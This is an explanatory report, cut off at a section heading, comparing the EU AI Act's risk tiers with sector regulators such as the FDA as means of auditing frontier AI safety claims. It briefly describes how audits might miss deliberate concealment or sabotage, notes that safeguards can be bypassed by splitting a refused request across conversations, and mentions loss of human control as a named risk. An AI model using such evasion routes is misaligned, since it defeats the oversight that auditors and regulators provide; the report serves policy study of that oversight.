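# Risk-Tier Regulation and Sector-Based Standards as Ways to Audit AI Safety Claims

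## Two regulatory designs and what it takes to check a safety claim

AI regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and official guidance that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, and especially frontier models, the most capable of these. Developers make safety claims about these models, stating that a model or system lacks a dangerous property or that a safeguard works. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot write working attack code, or that a filter stops it from answering certain questions about pathogens. People outside the company usually cannot check such claims directly, and how hard it is for them to do so depends partly on how their government regulates AI.

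There are two main designs for regulating AI. In the first, a legislature sets up risk tiers, which are legal categories with duties attached, and a developer must work out which tier a system or model falls into and meet the duties before release. In its pure form, this is a single law for AI in every industry. In the second, sector-based regulation, each industry's regulator handles AI under the law and standards that its field already has, without a central AI law. The medicines regulator handles AI in medicine, the aviation authority handles AI in aircraft, and the financial supervisor handles AI in banks.

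Actual regimes mix the two designs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) uses the closely related terms "horizontal", for one comprehensive law, and "vertical", for separate rules aimed at particular applications or types of AI. It places the EU's AI Act nearer the horizontal end and China's algorithm rules nearer the vertical end, and finds neither pure. Countries that build no frontier models mix the two just as clearly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Four in five of the public bodies it maps held mandates older than general-purpose AI, so even where a government has written something new about these models, the work often goes to an existing authority set up for other purposes.

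Sector regulators have also long sorted by risk. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the approach's popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers wanted to relieve industry of what they saw as too much regulation, and uses European meat inspection and Australian financial supervision as examples. Drawing on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry lists five tasks for any risk-based regulator: identifying who or what is at risk, deciding how much risk to tolerate, assessing the risks, categorizing them, and tying the categories to institutions and resources. An auditor depends heavily on the first two. Meat inspectors can test a carcass for *Salmonella*, but many AI harms have no agreed equivalent test. Fry argues that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties, whose probability and impact no one can calculate, more than ordinary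 risks.

### Before or after harm, one law or many

Whether regulation is organised by risk tier or by sector does not determine whether it applies before a product's release or afterwards. Some single-sector regimes have the strictest ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a company must meet before it sells or uses a product. A drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine, and an aircraft maker needs certification before its design carries passengers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that approval of medicines before sale became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people, while aviation leaders pressed for the American certification law of 1926 because they thought the public would not otherwise trust aeroplanes enough for the business to grow. General liability law, by contrast, covers every industry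 and mostly applies after someone has been harmed.

The argument for acting early is strongest where no remedy can undo the damage. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes this argument for AI systems that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, and *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) finds similar reasoning among legal scholars who would rather prevent injuries than compensate for them. But it is hard to write good rules for a technology that changes every few months. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Using California's 2025 frontier AI law as a model, the report proposes letting companies design their own risk management, requiring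 them to disclose the evidence behind it, and giving public bodies the means to check.

After an accident, an auditor has an event to reconstruct. Before one, the auditor has only test results, documents and people's accounts of what they did, all of which the developer largely controls. Ex ante rules therefore depend much more on the quality of checking. Schwab and colleagues draw a similar link in their classification of bans. A ban on what a system can do requires testing before release, a ban on a particular use requires policing conduct, and a ban on a harmful result requires incident reports and liability. In their twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions on what someone does with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. Most enforcement of these prohibitions on use has to wait until someone has misused a system.

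Legislators also have to decide what triggers a law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares rules that apply to a model, to a use, or to the company. American drug law applies to the product, which makes sense because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of anything the manufacturer does later. Bank supervision applies largely to the institution, since a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, and the comparison seems fair for a developer that keeps changing its models after release. They also point out that a law that applies only to models with dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for those properties. Lawmakers usually avoid this problem by setting a threshold of training compute (the arithmetic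 used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP), but compute is only loosely related to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini model of 2024 almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a California bill that year, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

### One model, three products

Suppose a developer claims that its frontier model gives novices no material help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, such as growing a pathogen. Three companies build products on the model: a triage assistant that ranks a hospital's incoming patients by urgency, a tool that screens CVs for employers, and a public chatbot. A hospital inspector could study the triage assistant for a year and learn nothing about the laboratory claim, because nobody in an emergency department asks the assistant how to grow pathogens. The capability, if it exists, is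 in the model that all three products share. Schwab and colleagues argue more generally that training establishes a model's capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application makes them visible. Even conclusive proof of the laboratory claim would not show whether the triage assistant ranks a heart attack ahead of a sprained wrist, or whether the CV tool marks down women.

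This is the main reason to combine the two designs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) defends a layered arrangement in which frontier rules address the harms that only frontier models can cause and sector regulators keep to the fields they know. Brundage and colleagues take a compatible view of auditing. They argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model the company builds on. A hospital's regulator therefore needs an audit of the underlying model, which it probably cannot carry out itself.

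### From a test result to a verified claim

Suppose the developer publishes a study in which novices with the model planned the procedure no better than novices with a search engine. That study is an evaluation, a test of what a model or system does. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, which is broader, an independent and qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims against a stated criterion, using evidence that may not be public, so that others can rely on the conclusion. Auditors may run their own evaluations, but they may also spend most of their time reading logs and interviewing staff.

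The published study falls short of a verified claim because a reader does not know how the researchers chose the novices, how much time the novices had, or whether the model's safeguards were on. The reader also cannot rule out that the company ran several studies and released only the most favorable one. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely settles these questions, and that when developers do give outsiders access, the developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work.

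Even an honest and competent study can mislead if readers take it to cover more than it did. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms, each of which the laboratory claim could suffer:

- The developer keeps many versions of a model. The study may cover the public one while staff use an internal version that refuses nothing.
- Settings drift. The version that the researchers tested had a strict filter, and an engineer later relaxed it or gave the model a new tool.
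- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses the full procedure in one conversation may answer it in harmless-looking pieces across ten.
- Security may be weak somewhere else. If a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the safeguards around the public product no longer matter.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, said it was "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that the problem grows as testers move from a single model to whole systems and then to several agents working together. Outside testing is still useful. Brundage and colleagues point to the British and American government institutes, whose testing before release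 found safety problems that developers then fixed.

### Four questions to ask of any regime

Because laws mix risk-tier and sector-based designs, a law's label is a poor guide to how well an outsider can check a safety claim made under it. Four questions are more useful for judging this.

1. What claim must the developer state? "Our model is safe" gives an auditor nothing to do. "Novices with this model, safeguards on, do no better than novices with a search engine" can turn out false.
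2. What criterion applies? Someone has to say how much help is "material". Schwab and colleagues took a hard line here when they coded laws: they did not count a duty to audit at fixed intervals if it was silent on what the audit examines.
3. Who checks, and with what access? The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which appeared in September 2026, found proposals for licensed private verifiers, for a single independent testing body, for government approval before release, and for outsiders who work inside the companies. Access matters as much as identity. By the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and they relied on the companies' goodwill for anything more and sometimes for funding.
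4. What follows if the claim fails? The consequence might be a delayed release, a fine, a public correction or nothing. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without power to act on its findings, and that outside the EU no jurisdiction in the sample put a binding duty to evaluate on a model developer.

### How much confidence an audit justifies

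Two audits of the laboratory claim could both find no problems and still deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), that grades the auditor's confidence in the conclusion. In principle, a high-level audit could therefore conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. At each higher level, the auditor has more access, puts in more effort, and relies less on the company's word.

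| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that need skilled probing; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
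| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware or monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
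| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, down to fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor could report at most that a few weeks of testing turned up no evidence of material help to novices, which is weaker than the laboratory claim itself. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat part of the developer's own study and confirm that customers get the same model that was studied. The auditor would need AAL-3 to have a good chance of discovering a second, more helpful model that the developer had not disclosed. Only AAL-4 aims for a conclusion that holds even if the company is working hard to cheat. The paper compares AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties.

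They judge that current practice reaches AAL-1 at most and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. One of the first audits to reach even AAL-1, in their view, was by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year.

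The scale is a proposal, and its authors describe the dates and prices as loose estimates. Several of them work at organisations that test models or promote auditing, so they know the work well but also stand to gain from more of it. Their assessment of current practice dates from January 2026, and NPR reported that by that September Anthropic and OpenAI had said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Still, there is little sign that the gap has closed. Krywko reports in *Scientific American*, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and in November Ziosi still listed a stronger assessment ecosystem among the things California needs. For now, auditors probably cannot provide the level of confidence that a law would require if it demanded high confidence in a frontier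 safety claim.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help answer different parts of the question of which design makes checking easier. Legal texts set out who owes what duties to whom, though a duty may go unenforced for years. Theoretical models of regulation predict how developers and auditors would behave under given incentives, but the predictions are only as good as the assumptions about those incentives. Experiments test checking more directly, since researchers can plant a known flaw and see whether an auditor finds it, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one. Researchers can also ask lawyers or officials to sort systems into tiers, which shows how clear the categories are, or survey regulators about their staff and skills, which shows how prepared they feel. Neither method shows whether anyone is safer as a result. Records of existing audit regimes, such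 as those for hiring tools or aircraft, come from real companies with money at stake, but these fields differ from frontier AI in ways that may matter a good deal. Case reports of particular incidents give the most detail about what a regulator knew and when, but they cover only incidents that somebody noticed, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often checks fail.

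## Legal texts: what the EU's risk tiers require and who checks compliance

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the fullest example of a law built on risk tiers. In July 2026, legislators adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that postponed many of the Act's duties and changed which systems some of them cover. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows these changes marked up in the text of the Act.

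The Act sorts systems and models separately. A system is an application such as a CV-screening tool, and its tier depends mostly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it at work. A general-purpose model's tier depends mostly on its capabilities. The claim that a model gives novices no material help with growing pathogens is about capability, so it falls under the model rules.

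### Tiers for AI systems

Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier, including scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases and inferring employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. From 2 December 2026, the ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

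The new bans matter for auditing because whether they apply can depend on how well a safeguard works. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a provider that never meant its image generator for such material still breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce that material without much technical effort and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The explanatory recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider that wants to stay out of the banned tier therefore needs evidence for a safety claim. But nobody has to check that evidence before release, and an authority will probably ask for it only after misuse comes to light.

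The high-risk tier, which carries most of the Act's duties, comes below the bans and is followed by a transparency tier. Under Article 50, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. For all other systems, the Act requires little beyond measures to support AI literacy among staff and otherwise relies on voluntary codes of conduct.

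### Two routes into the high-risk tier

A system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use.

The product route, in Article 6(1), covers a system that is a product under one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product. This includes many medical devices. Products in Section A of the annex are subject to the Act's requirements alongside the sector's own law. Almost none of the Act applies to products in Section B, which include aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. The sector's law has to include equivalent requirements instead.

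The use route, in Article 6(2), covers specific uses that Annex III lists under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A CV-screening tool falls under employment, and a hospital triage assistant falls under essential services, which include emergency patient triage. The triage assistant may also count as a medical device, in which case the provider follows the medical device procedure.

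A provider on the use route can also argue its system out of the tier. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 6(3) gives four grounds, any one of which is enough to show that a system poses no significant risk:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
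- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. So a tool that only converts CVs into a common format could probably fall outside the high-risk tier, while one that scores applicants on their personal characteristics could not. The provider itself decides whether its system is high-risk. If it decides the system is not, it must write down its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the reasoning if a national authority asks.

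The Omnibus made this decision harder for the public to check. The European Parliament and Council deleted two items from what a provider must register when it claims this exemption, including the short summary of why it considers the system not to be high-risk. The entry still names the ground the provider relies on but no longer gives its reasons, so a journalist or rival who doubts the decision must persuade an authority to request the full assessment.

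The product route depends heavily on the definition of "safety component". The Act's original definition covered components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. The Omnibus narrowed the first category to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and a recital adds that the provider determines that purpose. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control.

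Article 6(1b) narrows this exclusion, because a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a hospital ventilator contains an AI feature that saves electricity. The manufacturer says the feature has no safety function, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could stop the airflow. An auditor can test what happens when the feature fails, which is a firmer basis for a decision than the manufacturer's account of its purpose. However, someone still has to run that test, and the manufacturer makes the initial classification.

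### Conformity assessment step by step

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The provider sets up a risk management process, checks its training data for bias, and tests the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and at this stage the provider does the judging.
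2. The provider gathers the evidence into technical documentation, and either the provider or a notified body (an organisation that a member state has authorised for the task) assesses the system against the requirements.
3. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the result. It attaches the CE mark, enters most Annex III systems in the EU database, and keeps the declaration for ten years.
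4. If the provider later modifies the system substantially, it goes through the assessment again. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count.

For seven of the eight Annex III headings, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body, under a procedure called internal control. This group includes the CV tool, systems for grading students, and most systems for police work. The Commission, the EU's executive, can extend outside assessment to these uses without a new law, but Osborne Clarke's text of Article 43(6) requires it to consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

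Biometric systems are the exception. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. The notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can later suspend or withdraw the certificate it issues, which lasts at most four years before renewal. The provider chooses the notified body, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, in which case a public authority acts as the notified body.

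For products in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the sector's existing procedure and adds the AI requirements to it. That procedure often involves a notified body that already knows the product. But some sector laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards, and the European Parliament and Council confirmed that this option remains available when the product contains high-risk AI. To use it, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A product's AI can therefore be high-risk because the sector's law requires outside assessment, yet the manufacturer may still be able to choose a procedure without it.

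The Omnibus also gave the Commission a role in pre-market checks of a small group of systems. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible for that assessment, although notified bodies will carry it out on the Office's behalf. The rule excludes Annex I products, so it will mostly affect biometric systems.

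### Harmonised standards and their delay

The Act's requirements are broad, and an assessor cannot easily check a system against a phrase such as "acceptable" risk. Harmonised standards, which the European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still find that a system breaks the law, but it has to show why. If standards are lacking, the Commission can issue "common specifications" with the same effect.

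A good standard gives an outside auditor the criterion that the Act leaves open. It might specify which error rates a CV-screening tool must report and for which groups of applicants. A weak standard could be worse than none, because a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply without having shown much.

The standards are late. The European Parliament and Council cite this "delayed preparation" as one reason for the Omnibus, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment frameworks. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, a year later than planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission had proposed starting these duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards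 and other compliance tools were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates.

Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the high-risk duties will apply even if the standards are not ready. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the provider of a CV tool will assess its own compliance against the text of the Act alone, and an authority that disagrees will have little to support its objection. The later dates also exempt more systems. Cuatrecasas explains that if a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public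 authorities must still comply by August 2030.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, ready for the AI Office. It must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. Open-source developers do not have to keep the technical documentation or provide the information to those companies unless their model carries systemic risk.

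Under the Act, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a tenth of the threshold in the California bill of 2024. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

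Articles 51 and 52, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, also let the Commission designate a model on other grounds, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This partly covers capable models that fall below a compute threshold, but the Commission has to notice such a model first, because its developer has no compute figure above the threshold to report.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft and attack. No notified body takes part, the model needs no certificate before release, and the article does not mention independent evaluators.

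### The Code of Practice

Independent evaluators do appear in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that outside experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and names four dangers in particular: offensive hacking, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that signs the chapter promises to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases such a model, or within a short grace period if it has supplied an interim report.

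The Model Report comes closer to a checkable safety claim than anything in the system tiers. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The developer also describes its evaluations and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes cherry-picking somewhat harder. For the laboratory claim, this would mean including a few actual exchanges about pathogens as well as a score. The public gets much less, because signatories promise to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

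Signatories also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are sensible in principle, but the developer makes the comparison with the earlier model, and the second exception could apply fairly often where qualified evaluators are scarce. The developer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so an evaluator may confirm that a model meets a standard that another developer would consider too loose.

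By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. A company that refuses is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing protects a company less than following a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament and Council state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity.

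### What the Commission can demand

The Commission alone enforces the model rules, and it works through the AI Office. Three articles set out its main powers.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to provide its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The Commission may evaluate a model for compliance only if the documents have proved insufficient, but this limit does not apply when it is investigating systemic risk. Article 93 lets it request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a developer can be fined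 for intentionally or negligently ignoring one, refusing access or supplying misleading information.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's text of Articles 91 to 93 does not require developers to wait for the Commission before releasing a model, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) goes further than the articles when it describes the powers as allowing the Commission to evaluate models before release. The Commission may still learn about a model before release through a developer's notification or informal dialogue. Its authority over a model that a developer uses only internally is uncertain.

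The AI Office now has stronger investigative powers over some AI systems than over models. The European Parliament and Council made it the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. When supervising these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties on companies that resist. The articles on models give it no comparable right to inspect premises or question staff. An official who suspected that a developer had hidden an unfavourable pathogen study might therefore learn more by investigating the developer's chatbot than its model. It is unclear how far the AI Office could take this approach, because the investigation would have to concern a suspected breach of the rules for systems.

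### The four questions, tier by tier

The table applies the four questions from the previous section to each tier. The fines are maximums, and for large companies the higher of the two figures applies.

| Tier | What claim must the provider state? | By what criterion? | Who checks, and with what access? | What follows if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | None in advance | Article 5; for some image generators, "reasonable and adequate" safeguards | National authorities or the AI Office, usually after release | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
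| High-risk: Annex III uses except biometrics | The system meets the Act's requirements | The Act's text, plus harmonised standards once they exist | The provider; authorities can ask for the file | €15 million or 3%; withdrawal from the market |
| High-risk: biometrics | The same | The same | The provider if it has fully applied standards, otherwise a notified body that reviews documents and quality management | The same, and loss of any certificate |
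| High-risk: Section A products | The same, together with the product's own declaration | The Act and the sector's law | Whoever assesses the product under the sector's law, often a notified body | The same, and the sector's own penalties |
| Transparency duties | No formal declaration | Article 50 | National authorities or the AI Office, after release | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Documentation of training, testing and capabilities | The Act's lists of required contents | The AI Office, on request | €15 million or 3% |
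| Models with systemic risk | Evaluation results and risk assessment; for signatories, a reasoned Model Report | State-of-the-art methods; the developer's own limits on acceptable risk | The developer; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the AI Office, which can test the model | €15 million or 3%; orders to mitigate, restrict or recall |

In the high-risk tier, the provider formally claims that the system complies with the law. This gives an auditor a checklist but no single statement that could turn out false. The factual claims are in the technical documentation, which the public does not see. In the systemic-risk tier, the claims can be specific, but the developer largely writes the criterion for judging them.

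### Tiered laws in South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also combines use-based tiers with a compute threshold. Companies decide for themselves whether a system is "high-impact", though they can ask the ministry to confirm, and the law encourages outside certification without requiring it. Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Colorado's 2024 law regulated "high-risk" systems that make or strongly influence consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to carry out impact assessments, which the state's attorney general could demand to see, but the law did not require an independent auditor. The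 legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026, and pressure to narrow it continued, so the current statute may differ. As described here, neither law requires developers to submit safety claims to an outsider before release.

### Self-declaration and the power to test

Critics charge that the EU's tiers rest on self-declaration, and the legal text gives them considerable support. The provider of a CV tool describes its purpose, decides whether an exemption applies, judges the remaining risk acceptable and signs its own declaration. The developer of a frontier model counts its own training compute, chooses its evaluations and sets its own limit on acceptable risk. An error or a convenient assumption early in either process carries through to the end, and nobody outside the company has to check it before release.

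Defenders of the Act can reply that a false declaration is risky, because the Commission can test a model itself and punish a developer that misleads it. This is a serious argument for frontier models. If a developer told the AI Office that its model gave novices no material help, it would know that independent experts might repeat its study and that the Commission could then restrict the model. That risk could push the developer to do a better study in the first place, even if the Commission never acted.

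The reply is weaker in other respects. It does little for the CV tool of an independent software company, because a national authority supervises that tool, and the Omnibus lists delays in setting up those authorities as a problem. The AI Office also needs staff who can run a difficult evaluation. The European Parliament and Council added a requirement that the office receive adequate resources, but they left the amount to the ordinary budget. The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether the office has sufficient powers. The public might learn little even from a successful evaluation. Confidentiality rules protect what the developer hands over, and Articles 91 to 93 do not oblige the Commission to publish its results, so a hospital that builds on the model might never see them.

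Judging by the text alone, outside checking is therefore probably stronger for the most capable models than for most high-risk systems, even though only the high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. The Commission's powers could support something like an AAL-2 audit of a model on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, using internal documents, technical access and outside experts. These articles provide no clear basis for the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires. A developer that concealed a second, more helpful model would have a fair chance of going undetected unless an employee or an incident revealed it.

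## Legal texts: sector regulators, voluntary standards and government testing in the US and UK

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general AI statute like the EU's, so existing sector regulators oversee most AI products. Frontier models belong to no sector, so both national governments rely mainly on public institutes to test them. These institutes mostly need the developers' consent, whereas the US medical device regulator can keep an unproven product off the market.

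### How the FDA checks a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software under the same law as other medical devices. In February 2018, for example, it authorised ContaCT, a Viz.AI program that checks brain scans for signs of a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist by phone.

The FDA starts from a device's intended use, meaning who will use it, on which patients, and for what. Viz.AI claimed that ContaCT would alert a specialist to a suspected blockage sooner. It did not claim that the software could diagnose a stroke, and doctors still had to read every scan as usual. A diagnostic claim would have needed stronger evidence, because doctors might then have relied on the software alone. The manufacturer writes the statement of intended use, but the FDA can conclude from its advertising that the intended use is broader than stated.

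The intended use and the level of risk then decide which of three routes the device takes to market.

- In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.
- The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no such predecessor.
- Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices, and the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

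So the sector regulator has its own risk tiers. Because ContaCT had no predecessor, it took the De Novo route. Later stroke programs could use ContaCT as their comparison in a 510(k).

Viz.AI submitted a study of 300 past scans that compared the software's findings with those of two trained neuroradiologists, along with data showing that specialists heard about suspected blockages sooner. An FDA reviewer can ask how the company chose the scans, how often the software missed a blockage, and whether it did worse on some scanners than on others. Reviewers work mostly from the company's own data and seldom run a device themselves. But they can refuse authorisation until they get good answers, the FDA can inspect the company's records, and lying to reviewers is a crime. The agency also publishes a summary of its decision, so a hospital can read the results before buying.

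The FDA is in a much better position to judge an AI device that reads scans than any outsider is to judge a frontier model. The claim is narrow, experts can mostly agree on the right answer for each scan, and the company cannot sell the device until the FDA is satisfied. The 510(k) route, which most AI devices take, is weaker because the device only has to be about as safe and effective as an older one, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an even older device.

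### Agreeing on updates in advance

A manufacturer may want to retrain its software every few months, and a new submission each time would be slow. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers get approval for future changes when they first apply, by including a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Reviewers assess the plan together with the device, on any of the three routes.

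Suppose the maker of a stroke program wants to retrain it on scans from a new brand of scanner. Its plan might work like this:

1. The company describes the change: the same task and the same kind of patient, with one more scanner.
2. It commits to a method. It will keep a set of test scans apart from the training data, and it will release the new version only if the software still finds, say, 88% of blockages on every brand of scanner.
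3. It assesses what could go wrong. The software might improve on the new scanner and get worse on an old one, which is why the pass mark applies to each brand separately.
4. If the retrained version passes, the company releases it without asking the FDA again and keeps the results on file for inspectors. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

A company that wanted the program to also detect bleeding would need a new submission, because that is a different use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the agency also covers labelling, quality-system duties and which changes still require a new application.

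The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard warning that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. But the underlying law is binding. Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in 2022, and a manufacturer still needs authorisation for a significant change outside its plan.

The plan guards against drift between the version the company tested and the one it sells. No US federal law requires a frontier developer to agree on a pass mark with an outsider before it updates a model. The method assumes that the manufacturer can list its changes in advance, which is much easier for a program that does one thing. The FDA also has no reason to ask about anything outside the intended use, so its review of a triage assistant would not cover the laboratory claim.

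### Bank models and the UK's five principles

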